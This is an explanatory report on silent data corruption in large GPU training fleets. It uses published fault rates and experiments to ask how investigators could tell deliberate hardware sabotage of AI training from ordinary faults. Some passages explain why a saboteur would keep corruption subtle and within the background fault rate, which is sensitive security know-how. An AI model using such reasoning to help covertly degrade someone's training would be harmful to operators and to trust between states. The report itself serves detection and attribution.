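# Silent data corruption in large GPU fleets, and how to tell sabotage from faults

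## Silent data corruption, and why sabotage could pass for it

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that hardware produces without raising an error signal, so the program using it carries on as if it were right. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a faulty chip that adds 1 and 1 and returns 3 without warning.

Silent data corruption (SDC) most affects companies that train large AI models. They train them on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once, and one operator may run tens of thousands of GPUs across several sites. SDC is rare on any single GPU but routine across a fleet. In a 2025 account of its own data centres, Meta put the frequency at about one fault per thousand devices.

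Silent data corruption usually comes from problems such as manufacturing flaws or worn circuits. But a state that wanted to slow a rival's AI work could try to damage the rival's GPUs in a way that looked like ordinary wear. An investigator might then be unable to tell from the wrong results alone whether they came from a fault (an unintended defect or disturbance) or from sabotage (deliberate degradation).

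### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them. At each step the GPUs process a batch of text, predict each next word, and measure how far off the predictions were. That measure is the loss. They then work backwards through the model to find, for every weight, how much the loss would change if the weight rose slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient. In the simplest training rule each weight moves a small distance against its gradient:

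new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

A run repeats this many thousands of times, over weeks or months.

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, and one GPU would take far too long to process the training text, so operators divide the work in at least two ways. In data parallelism, several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and process a different share of the batch. In pipeline parallelism, the GPUs within one copy each hold some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results to the next GPU. At the end of every step, the GPUs average the gradients across copies and apply the same update to each copy, which keeps the copies identical. Operators periodically save a checkpoint, a record of the weights and training state, so that a failed run can restart from it.

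### Crashes, detected errors and silent errors

Hardware can spoil such a run with or without warning. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty GPUs at the Chinese company ByteDance, distinguishes crashes, detected errors and silent errors. In a crash, the program stops abnormally. In a detected error, hardware or software detects a bad value that it cannot repair and ends the job before the value spreads. Engineers know that something broke, and roughly when, after a crash or a detected error, but not after a silent error.

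Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a study from NVIDIA and Duke University, stress that SDC is a symptom of a hardware fault. This is more than pedantry. A worn chip and a tampered chip could both show the same symptom, so finding SDC leaves its cause open. (Usage varies a little. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) also counts software bugs among the sources. The narrower, hardware-only sense is the useful one for a question about damaged devices.)

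Error-correcting memory is the obvious defence, but it only protects numbers while they are stored. The hardware calculates a few check bits from each block of data and stores them alongside it. When the GPU reads the block back, the hardware recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A common design can repair one flipped bit per block and detect two. But if a faulty multiplier works out 3 × 4 as 13, the memory stores 13 with matching check bits and later returns it without reporting an error. Tung and colleagues place the danger in unprotected logic, the circuits that calculate and direct the work.

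Ordinary monitoring does not catch this corruption either. When Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones, memory error counts were unrelated to the wrong results, and clock speeds, temperature limits and status registers looked normal.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault happens once and leaves the chip unharmed, as when a particle from a cosmic ray flips a bit. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) suggests that radiation may matter more if companies start putting data centres in space. A permanent fault stays with the chip. Deutsch and colleagues give the example of electromigration, in which current gradually shifts the metal of the chip's wiring. An intermittent fault comes from a defect that is always there but causes errors only some of the time, perhaps when the chip is hot or heavily loaded.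 A connection whose resistance has risen can behave this way. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces intermittent and permanent faults to hidden flaws in the silicon, ageing, and aggressive voltage and clock frequency settings.

A transient error leaves no defective part for an investigator to find, and the same calculation on the same GPU comes out right the next time. A GPU with a lasting defect will make errors again, though possibly not soon. Most of the incidents that Zheng and colleagues describe came from GPUs with lasting defects. Sabotage would probably look like a lasting defect too, because a state would have little reason to cause a single wrong number.

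### One wrong multiplication

Suppose a GPU with such a defect multiplies 3 by 4. It writes the answer in a 32-bit format that works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. If the defect flips the last of the digit bits, 12 becomes roughly 12.000001. If it flips the lowest exponent bit, 12 becomes 24. Both are valid numbers, so the next operation uses them as usual. Some flips produce an obviously bad value, such as infinity or NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result), but these made up only about 1% of the corrupted values in the GPU faults that Tung and colleagues simulated.

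The GPU adds the product to many others to form one intermediate value, which feeds the next layer, and so on up to the loss. Rounding and later operations may absorb the error. If they don't, the error enters the backward calculation and makes this copy's gradient wrong.

Then the copies average their gradients. If the faulty copy's gradient for some weight is too high by 5 and there are 1,000 copies, the average is too high by 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. In general, an error of size *e* in one of *N* copies shifts the average by *e*/*N*. Averaging over a big fleet therefore shrinks a small error, but a flipped high bit in the exponent can produce an error in the billions, which is still in the millions after dividing by 1,000.

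The shift, whatever its size, now reaches every copy of the model. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a single persistently faulty device spreading corruption to all the nodes of a training cluster in this way. Because all the copies took the same wrong step, they still agree with one another, and comparing their weights would not reveal the error. At the next step the healthy GPUs calculate correct gradients for slightly wrong weights. The next checkpoint saves those weights, so restarting from it brings the error back.

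### Why a state might prefer slow damage

There are blunter ways to hold back a rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. It describes a ladder of escalation that runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. Attacks on data centres have already happened. On 1 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages.

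The victim of an attack like that knows immediately that it has happened, and usually has a fair idea of who did it. The victim can retaliate, and can start repairs the same day. Switching the machines off remotely would be less violent but nearly as conspicuous. If the checkpoints survive and the operator has other machines, a stopped run can also resume from the last checkpoint, so it may lose less than expected.

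With slow corruption, the GPUs keep running and the operator keeps paying for them, but the model comes out late or worse than it should have. Meta, writing about accidental faults, calls this an "illusion of progress" and reports that the effects of subtly corrupted gradients can take weeks or months to observe. If engineers discover after three weeks that something was wrong all along, every checkpoint from those three weeks is suspect. The damage grows the longer the corruption goes unnoticed, so a saboteur has a reason to keep it subtle.

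States have reasoned like this before, though not about AI as far as anyone has shown. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes malware from about 2005 that fed engineers false results from simulated nuclear detonations so that they would believe their tests were failing. *Fast16*, an analysis by the security firm Symantec, supports that account of the target but leaves open how the engineers reacted. Zero Day compares Fast16 to Stuxnet, the American and Israeli code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers wanted incremental damage that engineers could not trace to a cause, and hoped to buy time for negotiations. The authorship of Fast16 is still only inferred. The two operations are evidence that a state may want to confuse a rival's engineers, but they are only indirect evidence about GPUs because both targeted nuclear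 programmes.

Tampering with hardware is also not the most likely way to degrade a model. *AI Integrity* (2026), which defines model sabotage as an attack that degrades a model's capabilities or performance, treats the poisoning of training data as the main danger. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stayed nearly constant however large the training set was, so poisoning even a large training set takes little effort. Tampering with hardware requires access to the devices, or to whoever makes or manages them, and the saboteur would struggle to tell whether it was working. However, hardware regularly produces accidental faults that sabotage could be mistaken for, which helps a saboteur in three ways.

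Making sabotage look like silent data corruption conceals it, because operators already expect some GPUs to return wrong results. When they find a single GPU doing this, they normally replace it without opening a security inquiry.

Silent data corruption can take a long time to recognize because engineers who see a run misbehave suspect their own code first. Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers usually blamed the hardware only after they had exhausted every software explanation, which often took days or weeks. In one case, a silent error corrupted a count early in a calculation, and the program crashed later at a correct line of code. Engineers would suspect sabotage later still, after software bugs and ordinary hardware faults.

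Silent data corruption weakens an accusation of sabotage. Even if the victim is convinced, the accused state can answer that chips fail and cite the victim's own published fault records. The strength of the accusation depends on the background rate, which is the number of incidents or newly faulty GPUs that the operator should expect from faults alone. An operator who expects ten newly faulty GPUs in a month and finds twelve has almost no evidence of sabotage and will not persuade an ally.

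However, hiding among ordinary faults limits how much harm a saboteur can do. A saboteur who stays within the background rate, and whose errors are no worse than the usual ones, does about as much harm as faults already do, which operators tolerate. Doing more harm takes either more faulty GPUs than usual or worse errors from each, and an operator can in principle measure both.

### What is on the public record

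Two news searches, with results up to 1 December 2026, and one wider web search found no publicly confirmed case of a state covertly corrupting the hardware of an AI fleet. This doesn't prove that it has never happened. Victims have commercial reasons to keep quiet, governments classify such incidents, and a fully successful operation would look like ordinary hardware faults.

The closest reported cases are a theft and an attempted outage, not silent corruption. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, covers a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone said it had learned of one theft of intellectual property from a large American company's AI data centre, and of one attack on a component at a similar site that would have taken the facility offline for months if it had succeeded. It named neither company.

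In autumn 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated that it could change a model's answers by tampering with the underlying hardware (Scripps News, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The attack required network access and some protections to be switched off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. The capability is therefore plausible, at least under favourable conditions, but its use by a state against a training fleet is unconfirmed.

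### The order of an investigation

An investigator who suspects sabotage has five questions to answer, and it makes sense to take them in this order:

1. **Are the results wrong?** Training is noisy even on healthy machines, so the investigator needs to know what normal looks like, including the normal rate of faults.
2. **Which device produced them?** The culprit may be one GPU among tens of thousands, and it may err only occasionally.
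3. **Was it deliberate?** Evidence could come from the device itself, as traces of tampering, or from a pattern across the fleet that faults would be unlikely to produce.
4. **Who did it?** This is attribution: the judgement of who carried out the act and on whose orders. A GPU is unlikely to hold the answer.
5. **Should the victim say so?** A public accusation may deter a repeat. It also shows the other side what the victim can detect, and a false one could start a crisis over a batch of bad chips.

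Each answer depends on the earlier ones. For example, a confident claim about a foreign intelligence service is of little use if a software bug caused the wrong numbers.

A company that only wants to resume training can reasonably stop after the second question. ByteDance's procedure, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, removes the affected machines, resumes training, and confirms offline which GPU is defective so that it can be repaired. Stopping there would also help a saboteur, because a GPU that has been repaired or scrapped may no longer carry the traces needed to answer the third question.

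## How often faults corrupt results, and what they look like

An operator needs to know how many faulty GPUs to expect in an ordinary month before it can call a month's number suspicious. Several companies have published figures, but these cover different chips and count different things, so most need converting before they can be compared. Engineers also know a fair amount about which circuits fail, when they fail, and what kinds of wrong numbers result.

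### Early counts from ordinary processors

Older research attributed silent errors mostly to cosmic radiation. According to *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), a paper from Meta, those studies used a rate of about one fault per million devices. Companies with very large data centres later checked their CPUs and found a much higher rate.

Meta's first fleet report, published in 2021, found hundreds of corrupting CPUs in hundreds of thousands of machines, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Google's report, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), described a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines, a core being one of the many independent processors on a CPU. Both figures work out to roughly one per thousand machines, although Google counted cores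 and Meta counted CPUs. Neither company gave exact numbers, possibly for business reasons.

Wang and colleagues measured the fault rate more exactly, testing over a million CPUs at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months with 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer. They found 3.61 faulty CPUs per 10,000, and the manufacturer confirmed every one they reported. About 90% of the faulty CPUs failed a test before the machine went into production. Regular tests on machines already in service found 0.348 per 10,000.

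Around that average, the rate varied more than a hundredfold across nine CPU designs, from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000. The lowest figure must rest on a handful of faulty chips (two or three in a population of 300,000), so the true spread may be smaller. Newer designs did no better than older ones. This makes it hard for an operator to borrow a background rate from another company with different hardware.

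Google's more recent numbers are higher than Alibaba's. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption, across four generations of Google's computing platforms. These chips are test escapes, which are defective chips that passed the manufacturer's tests. Chip makers aim for about 100 defective parts per million in commercial products, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today, so Google's rate is roughly ten times the target. The estimate is a lower bound because Google's own tests miss some faulty chips.

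According to Meta (2022), a new server or CPU spends a few hours in testing at the vendor and then, at best, a couple of days at the integrator, the company that assembles the machines. These tests can easily miss a flaw that appears only with particular numbers or only after a year of use.

Meta also gave a figure in 2025 of about one fault per thousand devices, which it links to the increased density of silicon in accelerators, the class of chips for AI work that includes GPUs. Its engineers had already given the same figure in 2022, so the 2025 figure isn't evidence that faults became more common in between. The figure also has no stated time period, and one faulty device per thousand over a chip's whole life would be a much milder problem than one per thousand every month.

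### GPUs in training

The best-known GPU figures come from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Most were ordinary, obvious breakdowns. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) attributes more than 70% of the job interruptions to hardware failures of all kinds. Zheng and colleagues report that silent corruption accounted for only about 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, or six.

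We can compare runs of different sizes by counting incidents per GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. The Llama 3 period covered 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or about 21.2 million GPU-hours. Six incidents in that time is 0.28 per million GPU-hours.

Interruptions of all kinds were about 70 times as common as those caused by silent corruption. If interruptions grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about 47 times a day, and silent corruption would cause fewer than one of those stops. An investigator can therefore learn very little about silent corruption from a doubling in interruptions.

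Zheng and colleagues cite a silent corruption event every one to two weeks for Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google trains on its own accelerators, called TPUs. The figure comes without a chip count, so it can't be converted to a rate per chip. The rate would be 0.3 to 0.6 events per million chip-hours if there were 10,000 chips, or 0.06 to 0.12 if there were 50,000.

The most useful count comes from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a monitoring system that checks calculations during training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports that in 35 million GPU-hours, or about five months of running 10,000 GPUs, the system caught 18 incidents and identified 13 faulty GPUs. There are fewer GPUs than incidents because one GPU can cause several.

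A fleet of 100,000 GPUs runs 2.4 million GPU-hours a day. At ByteDance's rate it should expect:

(18 ÷ 35 million) × 2.4 million ≈ 1.2 incidents a day

The same calculation gives about 0.9 newly faulty GPUs a day, or 27 in a 30-day month. The table puts the GPU figures on one scale, assuming that the two halves of ByteDance's deployment had equal GPU-hours.

| What the operator counted | Count | GPU-hours (millions) | Per million GPU-hours | Per day on 100,000 GPUs |
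|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: interruptions from silent corruption | 6 | 21.2 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| ByteDance: all incidents caught | 18 | 35 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| ByteDance: incidents in the first half | 13 | 17.5 | 0.74 | 1.8 |
| ByteDance: incidents in the second half | 5 | 17.5 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| ByteDance: incidents that visibly broke training | 3 | 35 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| ByteDance: newly faulty GPUs | 13 | 35 | 0.37 | 0.9 |

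These counts are small, so chance alone makes them uncertain. If GPUs fail independently, a count of 13 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of about 7 to 22. For the fleet of 100,000, that means between 14 and 46 newly faulty GPUs a month, a range so wide that a few deliberately damaged GPUs would not stand out.

### Why the figures are not like for like

Meta's Llama 3 figure for silent corruption includes only cases that interrupted the run, whereas ByteDance's monitoring also caught errors that let training continue. Across all reported cases, ByteDance had nearly twice as much silent corruption per GPU-hour as Meta. But only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents led to an observable training failure. If those three are compared with Meta's six, Meta's rate is about three times ByteDance's. With so few cases, neither ranking is very reliable.

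Terminology also makes reported counts hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues mention an earlier ByteDance count of 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months, a category that evidently includes far more than confirmed silent corruption. They also report 40 faulty GPUs found by their own diagnostic system, but not the GPU-hours needed to calculate a rate. Some incidents that look like silent corruption are not caused by hardware. Lei and colleagues traced one alarm to a bug in the training software that had written data outside its proper place in memory.

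These counts all exclude undetected cases. To save time, ByteDance ran some of its checks on only a sample of calculations. Other methods later exposed one more faulty GPU, whose errors fell in a part of the model that the monitoring did not cover. Another GPU set off six warnings in a month, but engineers could not reproduce its errors with offline tests. So 13 is a minimum, though Lei and colleagues also replayed whole training tasks from time to time and found no other discrepancies, which suggests that the monitoring missed few GPUs.

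Reported fault rates also depend on screening. ByteDance puts every GPU through strict stress tests before it joins a training cluster, so its 13 had all passed those tests. Most of the CPUs in Alibaba's headline figure failed before production. That figure is about ten times too high as a baseline for faults in service, and an operator who used it could overlook a real excess.

ByteDance's rate also changed during the deployment, from 13 incidents in the first half to five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs from the pool. They are probably right, because a removed GPU can't cause further incidents, but the drop could also be chance. If the incidents were independent and the rate constant, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten.

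If the explanation is right, a new monitoring system first finds a backlog of existing faults, and the lower rate afterwards is a better guide to what is normal. An operator who settles on that lower rate and then adds 20,000 new GPUs, or switches on a better detector, will see the count rise again without any sabotage. The safest baseline is probably the operator's own record, kept separately for each chip model, age group and detection method. Published rates are useful for checking that this baseline is not wildly off.

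### Where faults come from and when they appear

*SiliFuzz* (2021), a paper on testing CPUs, distinguishes two kinds of innocent defect, logic bugs and electrical defects. A logic bug is a mistake in the design, so every chip of that design has it. An electrical defect affects one chip or a few, and often only a single core. If hundreds of GPUs of one model make the same mistake on the same inputs, a design bug or bad software is a more plausible explanation than independent wear.

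In about half of the faulty CPUs that Wang and colleagues examined, every core was defective. Sometimes the cause was probably a part that all the cores share, such as the cache (a small, fast memory on the chip). But in some CPUs, each core had its own copy of the part that failed, and the cores failed the same tests at rates that differed by several orders of magnitude. Wang and colleagues suspect flaws in design or manufacturing. Ordinary production therefore seems to be enough to cause a repeated pattern that looks deliberate.

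For GPUs, the best evidence on causes comes from the 23 faulty devices that Zheng and colleagues collected from ByteDance's fleet. The vendor's analysis suggested that long periods of intensive calculation put electrical stress on the circuits and slowly change their resistance, until some of the arithmetic comes out wrong. Only 25% of the confirmed cases showed up during burn-in, the heavy testing before deployment. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% around one year after deployment.

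They take this spread as a sign of cumulative wear rather than manufacturing defects. The timing supports this, but I don't think it is conclusive, because the recorded date is when somebody first saw an error, and the fault may have begun earlier.

Some of these GPUs give a wrong result every time the calculation that exposed them is replayed, while others do so in only one of 100 million replays. A GPU that errs so rarely could have been defective from its first day. Stronger evidence of wear is that a GPU's errors usually become more frequent after the first one, and can end in permanent failure. One GPU in the group got every 64-bit matrix multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal to do each one.

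The background rate of faults changes as GPUs age. An operator who installs 50,000 GPUs at once might well see a wave of new faults about a year later, all from the same delivery and none caused by sabotage. The exact timing depends on the GPU generation, cooling, workload and maintenance.

### The same GPU, under particular conditions

Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected was reproducible on the same GPU, seconds to days later. One GPU, which a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault, passed every offline test after they restarted it. A month later the corruption returned, and the tool reported the same fault. A clean test after a restart is therefore weak evidence either that the GPU is healthy or that the restart cleared away software somebody had tampered with.

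A recurring fault does not necessarily corrupt every run. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times under identical settings on one GPU with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, and repeated the faulty multiplication 920,000 times. The correct result was about −8.58 × 10²⁰, and the wrong answers took only three forms: a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity.

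Whether a fault shows depends on which part of the chip does the calculation. Zheng and colleagues studied four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in the 16-bit formats on their tensor cores, which specialise in this operation. On the general-purpose cores, each failed in the 32-bit format, the 64-bit format or both. Higher-precision circuits are larger and more complex, which may give faults more places to occur. But four GPUs is a small sample, and Lei and colleagues describe a GPU with the opposite problem. Its matrix unit returned wrong results in a 16-bit multiplication that its general-purpose cores handled correctly.

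The operation that exposes a fault also varies from GPU to GPU. Among the 23 GPUs, the first error appeared in plain matrix multiplication on four, in a step of mixture-of-experts models (which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network) on another four, and in attention, the step that relates words to one another, on three. It appeared in six other operations on two GPUs each. This is roughly what one would expect if the faults were in different circuits and each showed up when a program used that circuit.

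Whether a faulty GPU gives a wrong result can depend on the input values, even when the unit and the operation stay the same. Zheng and colleagues varied the size of the numbers fed to three faulty GPUs. In the 32-bit format, two gave wrong results across the whole range, while the third did so only within certain bands. Lei and colleagues saw the same kind of banding when they scaled the inputs on their own test GPU. Failing only on certain numbers in a certain operation is fairly typical of a worn or flawed circuit, but an engineer who doesn't know this could mistake it for careful sabotage.

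ByteDance's engineers disagree somewhat about memory. Zheng and colleagues say that error-correcting memory was not the source of their cases, but Lei and colleagues found a number that changed by one bit after the GPU stored it and before the GPU read it back, and the error correction raised no alarm. They found no corruption from the network links between GPUs, probably because several layers of checks protect that traffic. Given ByteDance's experience, wrong values that arose in transit would be unusual and worth investigating.

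### What the wrong numbers look like

An operator sees too few natural faults to catalogue the errors they cause, so Tung and colleagues simulated faults instead. They modelled two of the main processing blocks of a data-centre GPU down to the individual logic gates. In each trial they fixed one point in the circuitry permanently at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the contents of memory with those from a fault-free run. The trials took over three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. Another 28,000 cases ended in a hang or a detected error.

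Of the roughly 600 million corrupted values, 50.68% were zeros, 48.31% were valid but wrong numbers, and the rest were infinities and NaNs. The zeros came mainly from faults in the control logic, which schedules the work. When such a fault stops a calculation, the memory set aside for the result keeps its initial value, which was zero in the simulation. In a real training run, that memory might hold old numbers instead, so the share of zeros may differ in a fleet.

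A fault's location also affects how much output it corrupts. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of a processing block's output, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values. Most of the valid but wrong numbers differed from the correct value in several bits. Single-bit errors never exceeded 40%, compared with the 72 to 98% Alibaba reported for CPUs. An investigator who expects every natural error to be a single flipped bit would therefore wrongly find most GPU faults suspicious.

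Errors were more common in the low-order digits than in the exponent, so many changed a number only slightly. Evidence from real hardware partly supports this. Wang and colleagues found that faulty CPUs mostly corrupted the fraction part of a number, and one of ByteDance's GPUs was off by less than 0.001. Unfortunately, ordinary faults often produce the same small errors that a patient saboteur would want.

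The wrong values also tend to fall at regular intervals. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and the simulated errors repeated every 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions, depending on the faulty unit. This is probably because the chip assigns work in a fixed pattern, so a faulty circuit keeps receiving the same positions. Lei and colleagues found the same regularity on a real GPU, where the errors in a result of 768 by 2,048 numbers formed a regular grid, mostly in runs of four. They added an instruction to report which unit had calculated each wrong value, and every one came from unit 94.

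The simulation is a better guide to what errors look like than to how often they occur. Tung and colleagues spread their faults evenly over the circuitry, but real wear may affect some parts more than others. Their faults were also permanently stuck, whereas the GPUs at ByteDance often gave both right and wrong answers to the same calculation. Tung and colleagues argue that the pattern depends mostly on how the circuits connect, so other localised defects should leave similar traces. The grid from unit 94 is consistent with this. However, a regular pattern only shows where the damage is, because somebody who deliberately damaged the same circuit could produce the same grid.

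## What corrupted results do to a training run

A wrong value in a training run can have one of three outcomes. Later calculations may absorb it, leaving the model much as it would have been. It may cause something engineers notice, such as a crash or a sudden jump in the loss. Or it may shift the model's weights while the loss looks normal. A saboteur who wants to spoil a model without prompting an investigation needs the third outcome, and the shift must also make the model worse. Unnoticed shifts are common, but there is much less evidence that they harm the model.

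### Absorbed, visible or hidden

Whether a wrong value matters depends largely on which bit is wrong. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and colleagues trained small language models on one healthy GPU and used software to flip chosen bits in the inputs to its matrix multiplications. In a model with 60 million parameters, flipping the sign bit or the digit bits made no noticeable difference to the loss after 1,000 steps, even though one step in ten contained faults. Only flips in the high exponent bits had an effect, either raising the loss or producing NaN values.

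In a second experiment, on the exponent and sign bits, every run ended with different weights from the matching fault-free run, even the many runs whose loss stayed in the usual range.

Small errors are more disruptive in the whole numbers that direct a calculation than in the model's weights, because a slightly wrong weight is still usable but a slightly wrong position in a table may not exist. In one ByteDance case that Zheng and colleagues describe, a faulty GPU miscalculated the numbers that identify words in the model's vocabulary, and the program crashed when it tried to read past the end of its table.

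Large errors can also survive averaging across a big fleet. Lei and colleagues show a run on about 10,000 GPUs in which a hardware fault caused clear jumps in both the loss and the size of the gradient. ByteDance removed the faulty GPU and resumed the run.

Cases like this are easier to collect than hidden ones, so they can look more common than they are. Of the 23 faulty GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 13 were found during live training, and all 13 had interrupted a job. Only 3 of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues' monitoring system caught had shown up as training failures. The other 15 may have been harmless. But the system reports errors so that engineers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, so these incidents don't show what would have happened if nobody had noticed for months.

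### Training on machines known to be faulty

The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon Web Services, trained models on 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption, and paired each with a healthy server doing identical work. Their software fixed the order of the calculations so that healthy servers gave exactly the same results, which meant any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

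The first test compared results after each block of the model and replaced wrong values with right ones before the errors could spread. On the worst server, almost 3% of the values in one part of the model were wrong, while three servers made no errors in this test. Some wrong values were hundreds of times too large.

Next they let errors run through a whole training step and measured how far off the gradient was:

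relative error = size of (faulty gradient − correct gradient) ÷ size of correct gradient

Here the "size" of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The largest relative error in any step on any server was 5.1%. On 12 of the 15 servers, the error stayed below 2%.

Finally, they let the errors accumulate, training a model of about 8 billion parameters for 2,500 steps on each server. The loss curves were nearly identical to those from healthy hardware, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy run. One server made no errors until step 450, and then its model began to drift as well.

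The weights drifted at about the same rate on most servers, although some servers made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only nudges training onto a different path, and that the paths then separate even without further errors. If so, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of damage, because a harmless error would produce much the same distance.

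To test whether the drift affected what a model can do, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a particular task. They fine-tuned the model once per set on each faulty server, for 90 runs in total. In 28 of those runs, the model gave exactly the same answers as the one fine-tuned on healthy hardware.

In most of the other runs, the answers changed but the accuracy didn't change much. Apart from two runs that failed completely, the largest fall was under 3 percentage points, on a set of maths problems. Some models improved. The server with the worst gradient errors produced the best score on one set, 87.1% against 83.8% from healthy hardware. For comparison, shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server raised accuracy on one set by 3.7 points.

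On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, six faulty servers changed more answers than a different shuffle did (up to 21.5%, against 14.6%), so Ma and colleagues are not quite right to say that corruption changed no more answers than the shuffle. Their comparison also uses only one alternative shuffle, so it gives only a rough idea of normal variation.

The two complete failures came from the same server, whose models scored zero on two of the six sets. In one of those runs, the loss jumped too near the end of training for the model to recover. Two other servers had jumps midway through the same task and still produced good models, so timing evidently matters a great deal. Anyone who tested a model that scored zero would notice the failure and repeat the run.

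The experiment probably overstates the effect of one bad machine in a fleet, because each model trained entirely on faulty hardware, with no healthy copies to dilute the errors. On the other hand, 2,500 steps is short for pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from general text). None of the pre-training runs had a jump in the loss, and Ma and colleagues suggest the runs may have been too short or the model too small to produce one.

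### Why some errors do lasting damage

An error does more harm if it occurs while the GPU is calculating the gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward calculation, where the model makes its predictions, mostly had brief effects. Errors in the backward calculation go straight into the gradient and from there into the weights. The gradient in their runs normally had a size of about 2, but some backward errors raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹.

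Training software usually limits such jumps by gradient clipping. If the gradient is larger than some threshold, the software scales the whole of it down:

clipped gradient = (threshold ÷ size of gradient) × gradient

Gradient clipping with a threshold of 1 shrinks a gradient of size 1,000,000 by a factor of a million. This stops one bad value from changing the weights drastically, but it also shrinks all the correct entries to almost nothing, so the model learns very little from that step. If the size is infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero and the software discards the entire gradient. In a large run, an infinite value in one copy of the model could therefore waste a step's work by every GPU. Altenbernd and colleagues note this risk but did not test it because they had only one GPU.

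The effects can outlast the step. Most large models train with a method that follows a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one. In these experiments the rule was:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current gradient

A corrupted gradient keeps 90% of its influence on the optimizer's running average from one step to the next, and about 35% after ten steps. The optimizer also makes smaller changes to weights whose recent gradients have been large, and its record of gradient sizes fades far more slowly than the average. With gradient clipping switched off, one corrupted gradient pushed that record to infinity, and training stalled.

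Training can recover given time. The table shows the 60-million-parameter model's loss on held-out text after 1,000 steps, averaged over ten runs at each fault rate. Each fault flipped a high exponent bit in one matrix multiplication.

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

At the lowest rate, a run of this length contains about one fault, so the result shows only that a single bad step did no measurable harm.

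Frequent faults did raise the final loss in longer runs. Altenbernd and colleagues trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, with a fault every 100 steps on average, each lasting one to five steps. They injected the faults into the operations and bits that had done the most damage without stopping the run. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one, and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. Fault-free runs had reached those higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so the faults set training back by about a third, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The researchers describe their fault rates as stress tests, well above any that operators have reported.

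Where an error enters the model also affects how long the damage lasts. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 values at a time, in 1% of training steps, in two models of roughly 130 million parameters. For each part of the model, they recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end.

Errors in attention caused the most persistent damage. For each word, the model compares a list of numbers called a query with other words' lists, called keys, to decide how much each of those words should count. It then mixes a third kind of list, the values, in those proportions. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in the values, or in the layers that process each word separately, caused bigger jumps in the loss that mostly faded.

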